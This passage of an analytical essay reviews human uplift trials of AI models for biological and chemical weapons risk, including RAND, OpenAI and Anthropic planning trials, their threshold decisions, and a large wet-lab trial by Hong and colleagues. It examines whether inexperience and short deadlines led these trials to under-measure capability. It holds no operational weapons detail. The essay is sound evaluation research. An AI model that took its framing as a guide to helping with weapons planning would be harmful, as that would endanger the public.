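Inexperience and short deadlines are a less convincing explanation for RAND's result. Its teams had seven weeks, and most were meant to include someone who knew language models. The models' refusals probably held the teams back, but the black team's logs contain no evidence that greater skill with the model would have improved the plans. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's study, which gave people a short course and small tasks, and to Meta's six-hour trial. Neither could show how much a model would help someone with months of practice, though that help might have been small.

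It is reasonable to conclude from these trials that the models of 2023, with their safeguards, were unlikely to turn poor attack plans into workable ones for people like the participants. None of RAND's 15 plans scored 7 or more, the level its scale calls satisfactory. Even if the models had added 0.8 points, the top of the interval, the average plan would have scored about 4.3, which on that scale means multiple flaws. In OpenAI's study, very few people with or without GPT-4 scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, choosing an idea.

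That conclusion doesn't extend to better models. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the models they tested were from being able to help with attack planning, so their result can't be used to predict how soon a newer model might make a difference.

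## Developers' planning trials of 2025 and 2026 and their threshold decisions

Most of the public detail about planning trials after 2024 comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI's 2024 study tested GPT-4, a much older model.

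Anthropic publishes its trials in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model reaches the ASL-3 capability threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use CBRN weapons. In 2025, a model reached the ASL-4 threshold if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

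### The novice trials

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), Anthropic reports trials with its own employees and with outsiders from the contractor Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control groups had basic internet access, while the assisted groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

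Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it released together in May 2025. This time all the participants came from contractors. Each group had 8 to 10 people and a time limit of two days.

| Participants and model | Control score | Assisted score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal participants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic employees, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
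| Contractors, Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Contractors, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic took some care over elicitation. It removed the safeguards, which avoided the refusals that had slowed RAND's teams, and it let participants in the Opus 4 trial use Claude's extended reasoning and research tools. But it does not report how much practice participants had with language models, or any training before the task. Participants could use any software they liked but had no guidance on how to use it.

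The Anthropic employees are the closest these trials come to a group of practised users, since they presumably know Claude better than most contractors do. They gained 30 points from the model and the Sepal participants gained 26, but the ratio was the same. This is only weak evidence that practice made little difference, because the groups were small, their scores varied widely, and, as Anthropic notes in a figure caption, they used different preview versions of the model. One employee scored 91%, far above the assisted average of 57%, so a few people may have gained much more than average.

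No participant in either round produced a plan without critical failures. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still well short of ASL-3 and kept the model's ASL-2 safeguards, but it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger ones.

### The rule of 2.8 and 5

Before testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic registered an average assisted score of 80% as a sign of ASL-3 capability. It also said that a ratio of 5 or more between the arms would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic used the same two ratios for Opus 4, with a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5.

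Anthropic attributes the ratios to its threat analysis but doesn't show how it derived them. It also says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate how a trial result translates into real-world uplift, but doesn't describe the model. A commenter on *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, an online forum post, welcomed the numerical thresholds but asked why the Responsible Scaling Policy itself contained only a vague description.

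The upper ratio could not have been reached in this trial. The control group for Opus 4 averaged 25%, so even if every assisted participant had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4. The alternative of 0.8 could not have been reached either if it means a difference of 80 percentage points. If it means an average score of 80%, as in the earlier card, it corresponds to a ratio of 3.2. The lower ratio, 2.8, corresponds to an assisted score of 70%.

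A ratio of scores is also hard to compare with a ratio of risks. Every plan in both arms contained critical failures, so none was workable, and the ratio of success rates would be zero divided by zero. Partial credit avoids this floor effect, but a plan that earns 63% of the marks doesn't have a 63% chance of working. A participant who more than doubles their marks may still have almost no chance of success, or may be one correction away from a workable plan.

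Anthropic made one deliberate allowance in setting the rule. Its threat analysis concerned uplift in a real-world trial, where people would also need materials, hands-on skill and persistence. Anthropic considers the text-based trial a much weaker proxy because writing a plan requires neither materials nor hands-on skill. It could therefore have required a higher ratio in the text-based trial, but it kept roughly the same one to be conservative. It describes no allowance for short sessions or for participants who were new to the tool. The conservative choice might also cover these effects, but the extent is unknown because Anthropic didn't estimate the size of either.

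### How close Claude Opus 4 came

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. The assisted group would have needed to average 70% instead of 63% to reach a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" and released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It left Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, at ASL-2.

The trial was far too small to show whether Opus 4's ratio was above or below the limit of 2.8. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points without saying what the 13 points represent. If they are the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval on the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If they are a standard error, the interval is much wider. Scoring also affected the ratio, which fell from about 2.1 to 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Deloitte revised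 its rubric. That drop is twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the limit.

Anthropic also had evidence from outside the trial. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. On one of two long virology tasks that the model did by itself, it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as positive evidence of ASL-3 capability. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the required 27. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the company's chief scientist warned that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create biological weapons. Anthropic's formal wording was more guarded, describing the safeguards as "precautionary and provisional". Ho and Berg (2025) quote this phrase in *Do the biorisk evaluations of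 AI labs actually measure the risk*, where they ask what such tests measure.

### From novices to experts

Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to its best models, another novice trial could do little to change how it released them. Anthropic still had to determine whether a model had reached ASL-4, which concerned people who already had expertise. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic lists only automated tests under ASL-3 and puts its human virology trial under ASL-4.

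The participants were PhD-level experts, who were asked to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its scoring. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 out of 1. Anthropic reports that this was 1.97 times the average of the internet-only group, which implies that group averaged about 0.339. In an earlier trial of the same kind with Opus 4, the ratio was 1.82.

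Anthropic registered in advance two results that would each be "an important signal of increasing model capabilities": a ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the assisted group. Opus 4.5 users clearly missed the second mark, averaging 5.8 failures, but they only narrowly missed a ratio of 2, scoring 0.668 when they needed 0.678. The assisted arm had 10 people and the control arm had 11, as Anthropic disclosed in a later card, so one somewhat better protocol could have changed the ratio result.

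Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. It described its thresholds as highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and it warned that a good written protocol may not predict success in the laboratory. It also said that no single test determines the decision, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, make after considering all the evidence.

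The table shows how much larger each ratio needed to be to reach the relevant mark. If better practice with the model would have raised a ratio by that much, the trial's conclusion would have changed.

| Trial | Ratio | Mark | Increase needed | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, novices | 2.1 | 2.8 | 33% | Below ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, novices | 1.70 | 2.8 | 65% | Below ASL-3 |
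| Claude Opus 4, novices | 2.53 | 2.8 | 11% | Could not rule out ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, experts | 1.97 | 2 | 1.5% | Below ASL-4 |

None of these increases is implausible. In the invented five-hour example earlier, full knowledge of the tool doubled the risk ratio. Anthropic treated an 11% shortfall as too close to call at ASL-3, but did not take the same precaution over a 1.5% shortfall at ASL-4. The thresholds had different purposes, since 2.8 was meant to bound the risk and 2 was only an early signal. Still, the trials were about equally imprecise, so Anthropic's allowance for error evidently depended on more than the trial results.

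### The effect of extra days

Changing the deadline between trials can also make models harder to compare. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic attributes the control group's higher score in the Opus 4.5 trial to the extra time, and compares each assisted group only with the controls from its own trial.

Going by the published ratios, the control score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34 and the assisted score from 0.50 to 0.67. The gap between the arms therefore grew by almost half, from 22 to 33 points, but the ratio rose by only 8%, which on its own would look like a small improvement over Opus 4. The effects of the better model and the longer deadline on the gap can't be separated, because both changed at once and different people took part.

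According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), participants in the company's recent virology trials had only 16 hours for the task, spread over three or four days. The extra days give people time to rest and think, but not months of practice.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the changed mark

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the weapons thresholds in its policy with two new ones. CB-1, which is much like the old ASL-3 threshold, covers giving people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic also said it would put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" tests and more on an overall judgement of risk.

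Anthropic repeated the virology trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence. Twelve worked with Mythos Preview, ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six with only the internet. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that their protocols were significantly better than the control group's, but nobody produced a complete one.

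The threshold for this trial was an average below 1.8 failures, and the result of 4.3 was well above it. Under the threshold for Opus 4.5, which was 4.5 failures, the same result would have counted as an important signal. Anthropic justifies the new threshold on the grounds that the task concerns a known, published protocol. That is a reasonable argument about what the task can reveal, but it applied equally to the earlier trial if the task was the same. The two cards also give different averages for Opus 4.5 (5.8 and 5.6), so the scoring may have changed slightly, and a difference of that size could move 4.3 across the old threshold.

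The average scores are harder to establish because Anthropic shows them only in a chart. One reported reading puts them at 0.64 for participants with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group, which would make the ratio 2.4. The mark of 2 that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5 falls between these ratios, and neither is reliable enough to cite until someone confirms the control score.

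In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic's criterion was at least one plan that graders judged both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, provided the results stood out from those of earlier models. This criterion is better than an average for detecting a few unusually capable users. No plan met it, and the graders found technical gaps even in the best ones. They also noted that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

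Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2. For CB-1 it found confidence either way difficult, and applied strong safeguards.

### What experts can and cannot repair

Recruiting experts removes inexperience as a cause of a low result. A biologist can ask a precise question and may recognise a wrong answer that would set a novice back by days. Experts also more closely resemble the people the higher thresholds concern. But a trial with experts is weak evidence about the gain for novices, who start from a lower baseline and may need quite different help.

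Recruiting experts also doesn't remove inexperience with AI. Very few of the experts in OpenAI's 2024 study used language models daily. Anthropic describes the participants in its Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview trials by their scientific training, not by their skill with AI. The results could therefore understate what the same experts would achieve after some months of using the tool.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic partly checked whether gaps in participants' elicitation or tool use had limited their results. It had the model attempt the virology task five times without a human participant, using software that gave it more tools. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the participants' 4.3, so there is little sign that participants missed much that the model could have supplied on its own. An expert who was also very good at using the model might have done better than either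 the participants or the model alone, but the trial didn't include a group of such experts.

### Adding skilled AI users

For its catastrophic-scenario trial of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams of three. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a "power-user" of language models. Including a power-user addresses the problem of experts who are new to AI, and the mixed teams resemble a real group that recruits the skills it needs.

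However, all five teams had a skilled AI user, so the trial can't show how much that person added. RAND's study had the same weakness. To measure the value of AI skill, Anthropic would have needed similar teams without a skilled AI user, and teams of both kinds with access only to the internet.

The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic gives no scores for the teams. In a chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The model provided "significant uplift" over the internet-only group, but the card gives neither group's average nor a confidence interval. With three people in the control group, the interval would probably be very wide.

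Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise in which six PhD-level biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and called the exercise its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability.

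Six pairs are too few for that conclusion. If specialist knowledge made no difference, two non-specialist pairs would take the top two places one time in five, and they could still do so occasionally if specialists had a real advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That would mean AI saved a large amount of time, but no team tried the work without it.

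The most useful evidence on inexperience in this card is Anthropic's qualitative finding, from the chemistry tests, that the model provided more capability to people with more scientific expertise and better elicitation. Anthropic also expected that better prompting and software would reduce some of the failures that hinder "naive usage", such as invented citations and forgotten instructions in long sessions. It does not estimate how much the way people used the model affected what they got from it.

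Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It still added new restrictions on advanced biology to Claude Fable 5, the version for general release.

### Decisions without a new trial

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic ran only automated tests and no new human trial, explaining that the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on some of these tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology, and concluded that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2 either.

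Judging Opus 5 by comparison with Mythos 5, instead of running a new trial, saves weeks of work. The comparison is sound if Mythos 5 is at least as capable and its own trial was informative. But any weakness in that trial carries over. If participants failed to get the most from Mythos 5, the estimate for Opus 5 will be too low by a similar amount, and there is no new trial to reveal the error.

Anthropic returned to human testing for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but criticises the verdict for relying too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It also objects that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, and suspects that one automated test under-elicited the model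 by giving it much less computing time than it could have used. Replacing human participants with automated tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer will measure a model's full ability.

### Sensible caution or an irreversible verdict?

Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 can be defended as an allowance for under-elicitation. The participants had two days, may have had little practice, and came within seven points of the limit. An attacker with more time might well have exceeded it. Because under-protecting a dangerous model is worse than over-protecting a safe one, it makes sense to act before a trial proves that the model is dangerous. The trial also had some influence on the 2025 decision. Anthropic cited low ratios when it kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, so it might have released Opus 4 without the stronger safeguards if the result had been lower.

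By 2026 it is harder to see how a trial could lower a model's classification. Anthropic writes that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", and it treats Opus 5 as CB-1 partly because that model is more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which it had already placed there "conservatively". It doesn't say in either case what trial result would be compelling. A short trial that found no uplift wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic could reasonably attribute the result to participants' inexperience or lack of time. A critic could therefore fairly say that no trial of the usual kind can overturn the classification.

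A long trial with practised users could still exclude a dangerous gain in principle, if Anthropic said beforehand what result it would accept. The company has supported longer studies of hands-on skill, which might help. Without that advance commitment, the safeguards may be justified, but the CB-1 label is poor evidence of how much novices gain. The label means that Anthropic could not exclude a dangerous gain, and the last novice planning trial behind it, with Opus 4, had at most ten people in each group.

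## Trials in the biology laboratory

Planning trials can't show whether people could carry out the plans they wrote. To measure hands-on skill, researchers have put beginners in real laboratories with harmless materials and compared those who had a model with those who had only the internet. Very few such trials exist, and only one large trial, by Hong and colleagues, has detailed published results. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. They ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

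Participants had up to 156 hours, roughly ten times what Anthropic's planning trials allowed, and everyone received some training in AI. The researchers logged how much each person used the models and when they finished each task. The trial is therefore the best evidence so far on whether inexperience and deadlines hide uplift in laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three, called the core sequence, represented the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

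Everyone took a self-paced, four-hour course on language models before random assignment. It covered writing prompts, uploading images and documents, and dealing with facts the models made up, but used no examples from the study. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the assisted arm and 76 to the control arm. People in the assisted arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including those released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals were probably less of an obstacle than they had been for RAND's teams.

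Participants were not allowed to study for the tasks or use the study's models outside the 39 four-hour sessions. The 156 hours therefore included all their reading and thinking as well as their laboratory work. A real attacker could study between laboratory sessions and return with better questions.

The table shows the share of participants in each arm who succeeded. The rounded percentages come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026), the team's summary of the trial.

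| Outcome | Assisted | Control | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

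Four assisted participants and five control participants succeeded on the primary outcome (last row; P = 0.76). Two more successes in the assisted arm would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit, with P = 0.059. This was a one-sided test, meaning it tested only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the assisted arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded (P = 0.025, also one-sided). Excluding people who stopped attending can upset the balance that random assignment creates, but 64 people remained in each arm, so uneven dropout is not an obvious explanation for the difference. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to models "did improve" cell culture, which is plausible but a stronger claim than their planned test supports.

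### Why the main result is so uncertain

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, which would have given the trial 90% power. The tasks were much harder than their pilot work had suggested, and only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. At that rate, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the completion rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. A trial would need more than 300 people in each arm to have 80% power to detect the smaller gain.

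The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Given that requirement, about four people across both arms would have completed all three core tasks if success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, but nine did. Some participants were evidently much better than others, and the result depended heavily on which arm those few people happened to join.

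To get a more precise estimate, the team combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of tasks. The model estimates the effect on each task partly from the results of the others. For a typical task of the same general kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

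For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the assisted arm did slightly worse on it. The higher estimate comes from the other tasks, so it is reliable only if AI affects all the tasks in a similar way. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, though the alternatives they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

### Progress without completion

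Counting partial progress reduces the floor effect, and the assisted arm looked better by this measure. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. More assisted than control participants completed each step except the last one in cloning. For each of these tasks, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

A score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who completes a task's fifth step has also completed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. A few able participants in one arm could therefore put that arm ahead on many steps.

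Some of the early steps also measure activity more than competence. Participants got credit for starting a task and for requesting materials, even if the materials were wrong. In the cloning task, model-assisted participants made their first request sooner than the control arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Requesting the wrong materials sooner doesn't bring anyone closer to finishing, though an earlier start may matter for someone who would otherwise give up on the first day.

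### Signs that participants under-used the models

Assisted participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes, but their total use ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens (roughly a million words). Of them, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong in an experiment. Hong and colleagues conclude that the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

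Both figures probably exaggerate the problem. Thirteen assisted participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and people who leave early have low totals however well they use a model. The image count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the team couldn't export files from Claude. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so some of the 40% may have uploaded images to Claude.

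METR (2026) says in its post on the trial that more data would be needed to know whether more images would have helped. Earlier in 2025, image-based help could be poor. While preparing *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to text, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Ignoring a feature like that is sensible and does not show a lack of skill.

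However, models were quickly getting better at interpreting images at the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of questions in which a beginner shows a model a picture of a laboratory problem. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025, while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. Participants who had learned from older models that sharing images wasn't worthwhile may not have noticed the improvement.

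### Evidence against a simple skill explanation

Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI on cell culture in the trial depended on participants' self-reported experience with language models, and found no significant relationship (P = 0.12). For each standard deviation of extra experience, the odds ratio for the effect of AI was multiplied by 0.57 (95% interval 0.28 to 1.16), which is weak evidence that more experienced participants gained less from AI. If lack of skill with AI had greatly reduced the effect, they should have gained more.

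The overall odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8. Taken at face value, a multiplier of 0.57 would make it about 1.0 for someone one standard deviation above average in experience and about 3.1 for someone one standard deviation below. The multiplier's interval is too wide to establish that experienced users gained less. But even its upper end would raise the odds ratio only to about 2.1, so a large benefit from this kind of experience is unlikely.

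This finding may not apply to other kinds of experience with AI. Participants rated their own experience, and most were students who may have used chatbots mainly for essays or programming, which doesn't necessarily prepare someone to diagnose a failed experiment. The course may also have taught the least experienced participants the basics, which would narrow the gap between them and the others. The analysis covers only cell culture, for which participants could get usable step-by-step instructions fairly easily. Skill with AI might matter more for cloning, but too few participants succeeded at cloning to test that.

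Heavier use didn't clearly predict success at cell culture either. The table shows how the odds of success changed with each standard deviation of extra use within the assisted arm. The last column applies the interval to the arm's overall success rate of 69%.

| Measure of use | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Success rate implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session | 1.39 | 0.71 to 2.73 | 61% to 86% |
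| Images uploaded | 0.95 | 0.59 to 1.52 | 57% to 77% |

Hong and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to more success. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect, and these results are also compatible with quite a strong relationship, since heavier users' success rate could be as high as 86%.

Participants' opinions are harder to reconcile with the skill explanation. Between week 2 and week 8, assisted participants became less convinced that the models were helping them. If they had been learning to get much more out of the models, their opinion should have risen. Over the same weeks, control participants became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the assisted arm's disappointment to the limits of the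 models rather than the difficulty of the work. But someone who never learned to write good prompts would also be disappointed, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Other evidence from the trial suggests that better prompting might not have removed every obstacle. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how a technique should look, which is hard to convey in text. In the cloning task, the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A more skilled user might have caught some of these errors, but a beginner in biology has little basis for doing so, even if they know a lot about AI.

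Non-verbal reasoning, which the team measured at the end of the trial, was the only characteristic that clearly predicted success at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds of success, whether or not participants had access to a model.

### Why self-chosen use cannot settle the question

Random assignment determined who had access to a model, but participants decided how much to use it. Heavy and light users may therefore have differed in ways that affected their success. For example, people who were struggling may have asked the model more questions.

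Suppose the assisted arm has 100 people, half of them quick learners and half slow. Heavy use of the model raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, from 70% to 90% for quick learners and from 40% to 60% for slow ones. Because slow learners need more help, 40 of them use the model heavily, but only 10 quick learners do. Heavy users then succeed 66% of the time and light users 64%, a difference of only two points even though the real effect is 20.

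The bias can also run the other way. Suppose heavy use makes no difference, but motivated people succeed 80% of the time and everyone else 40%. If 40 of the 50 motivated people use the model heavily, but only 10 of the 50 others do, heavy users succeed 72% of the time and light users 48%. Someone comparing those rates would wrongly conclude that heavier use added 24 percentage points.

This second possibility matters for interpreting AISI's laboratory research, whose result was the opposite of Hong and colleagues'. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The extra interaction may have helped them, or more determined people may have both used the model more and succeeded more often. AISI describes this result in two sentences, without giving the number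 of participants, the length of the studies, participants' experience with AI, or a control group's results. That is too little detail to outweigh a published trial or explain why the two results differ.

The number of tokens a participant uses is also a poor measure of skill. A skilled user might solve a problem with one photograph and two precise questions, while an unskilled user might spend an afternoon disputing answers that misinterpret the problem. Researchers could read the transcripts and score the quality of the questions, but better biologists would probably ask better questions regardless of their skill with AI. To measure the effect of that skill, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to much more training than others, whereas Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same four hours.

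### What a different deadline would have shown

Hong and colleagues report that assisted participants succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, with a 95% interval of one to 11 days. This is the time-saved measure described earlier, with a limit of 53 days. The difference in median time to success was larger, with half of the assisted arm succeeding by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45.

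These figures also show roughly how the result would have changed with a different deadline. The average times imply that on a typical day of the trial, about 37% of the assisted arm and 26% of the control arm had already succeeded, a ratio of 1.43. The ratio at the end was 1.25, so it must have fallen during the trial as the control arm caught up.

The simple model used earlier for invented trials gives a rough idea of the size of the change. If each arm succeeds at a constant rate and loses no time to learning the tool, rates that match the final results would put the halfway points at days 32 and 46, very close to the real ones. The table uses those rates to estimate the results at other deadlines. The eight-week figures are the trial's actual results.

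| Length of trial | Control | Assisted | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 33% | 44% | 1.33 | 11 points |
| 8 weeks | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 14 points |
| 16 weeks | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 10 points |

The 16-week row is the least reliable because it assumes that people who hadn't succeeded after eight weeks would go on to succeed at the same rate as before, but some may never have succeeded. The four-week row is more reliable, though nobody could have finished in a trial of only a few days, because the task takes longer. For cell culture, the eight-week deadline probably didn't hide a much larger effect. A shorter trial would have given a somewhat higher risk ratio, but with a wider margin of error because fewer people would have succeeded.

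The assisted arm was ahead almost immediately. Half of its members passed the warm-up task in about two days, compared with three days in the control arm, and they typically needed five attempts instead of eight. By the end of the trial the arms were nearly level on that task, with 82% of the assisted arm and 78% of the control arm having passed. This timing also gives little support to the idea that participants lost weeks learning how to use AI, since the arms would then have progressed together at first and separated later.

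The early advantage makes a long learning delay unlikely for the simpler tasks, but it doesn't rule out weak prompting or improvement that takes longer than eight weeks. Someone who prompts weakly throughout can have an advantage from the first day and still get only part of the benefit the model could provide.

For the core sequence, the data can't show which way a different deadline would have moved the result. There were only nine successes, and a shorter trial would have had fewer. A longer one might have favoured the assisted arm, because more of its members were partway through cloning. In that arm, 22 people had reached an intermediate goal for cloning and 12 had finished, compared with 18 and 14 in the control arm. If everyone who reached the intermediate goal had finished, the risk ratio for cloning would have risen from 0.85 to 1.21.

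But more time could also have helped the control arm. Its members generally succeeded at cell culture later than the assisted arm did, which left them less time for virus production. The models' errors may also have stalled the assisted participants who were partway through cloning, in which case more time with the same models might not have helped them.

A longer trial would have been more informative. If more time had raised the control arm's completion rate to 20%, the same 153 people would have given the trial somewhat more than 50% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, instead of 36%. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials or larger pilots for this reason.

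### A three-day trial at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos study shows how much the results of a small laboratory trial can depend on the time allowed. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024, and five had only the internet. The paper's description of the participants doesn't include how much they had used AI.

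On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, so the risk ratio fell from 3 to 1.33. With groups this small, even the first result could easily be luck. If ChatGPT had made no difference, the group with ChatGPT would still have come out at least that far ahead about one time in four.

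Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. Their help reduced the effect of inexperience with AI, but it made the comparison harder to interpret because the control group received help too. Some participants using ChatGPT found its answers so long that reading them slowed their work.

The Los Alamos researchers thought the task was too easy because most people without AI eventually completed it. For future trials, they recommended a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, and suggested adding constraints such as a time limit to make tasks harder. This would leave room to show a large benefit from a very helpful model, but it would also risk a floor effect, which Hong and colleagues saw with the core sequence even after eight weeks.

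### What the upper bound covers

Hong and colleagues write that their pooled estimate excludes average effects above about 2.6 times. This figure is the upper limit of the pooled credible interval, 2.62. By coincidence, the confidence interval for the core sequence has the same upper limit, but it comes from a separate calculation with only nine successes.

The pooled bound applies to the average effect of giving people like these participants access to mid-2025 models. Most participants were undergraduates around Boston who had taken a four-hour course in AI. They had 156 hours to work in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with extra tools built around the models.

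A bound on the average effect also does not limit what a skilled minority could gain. Suppose that all participants had the same chance of success without the models, and that using them well tripled that chance for a fifth of the assisted participants while the rest gained nothing. The average risk ratio would then be 1.4, almost exactly the trial's estimate. The trial found no sign of such a group, but its subgroup analyses were too imprecise to exclude one.

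For attackers with more than eight weeks, the bound could be too high for a task like cell culture, or too low for a task that beginners almost never complete alone. The size of the error can't be estimated from the trial.

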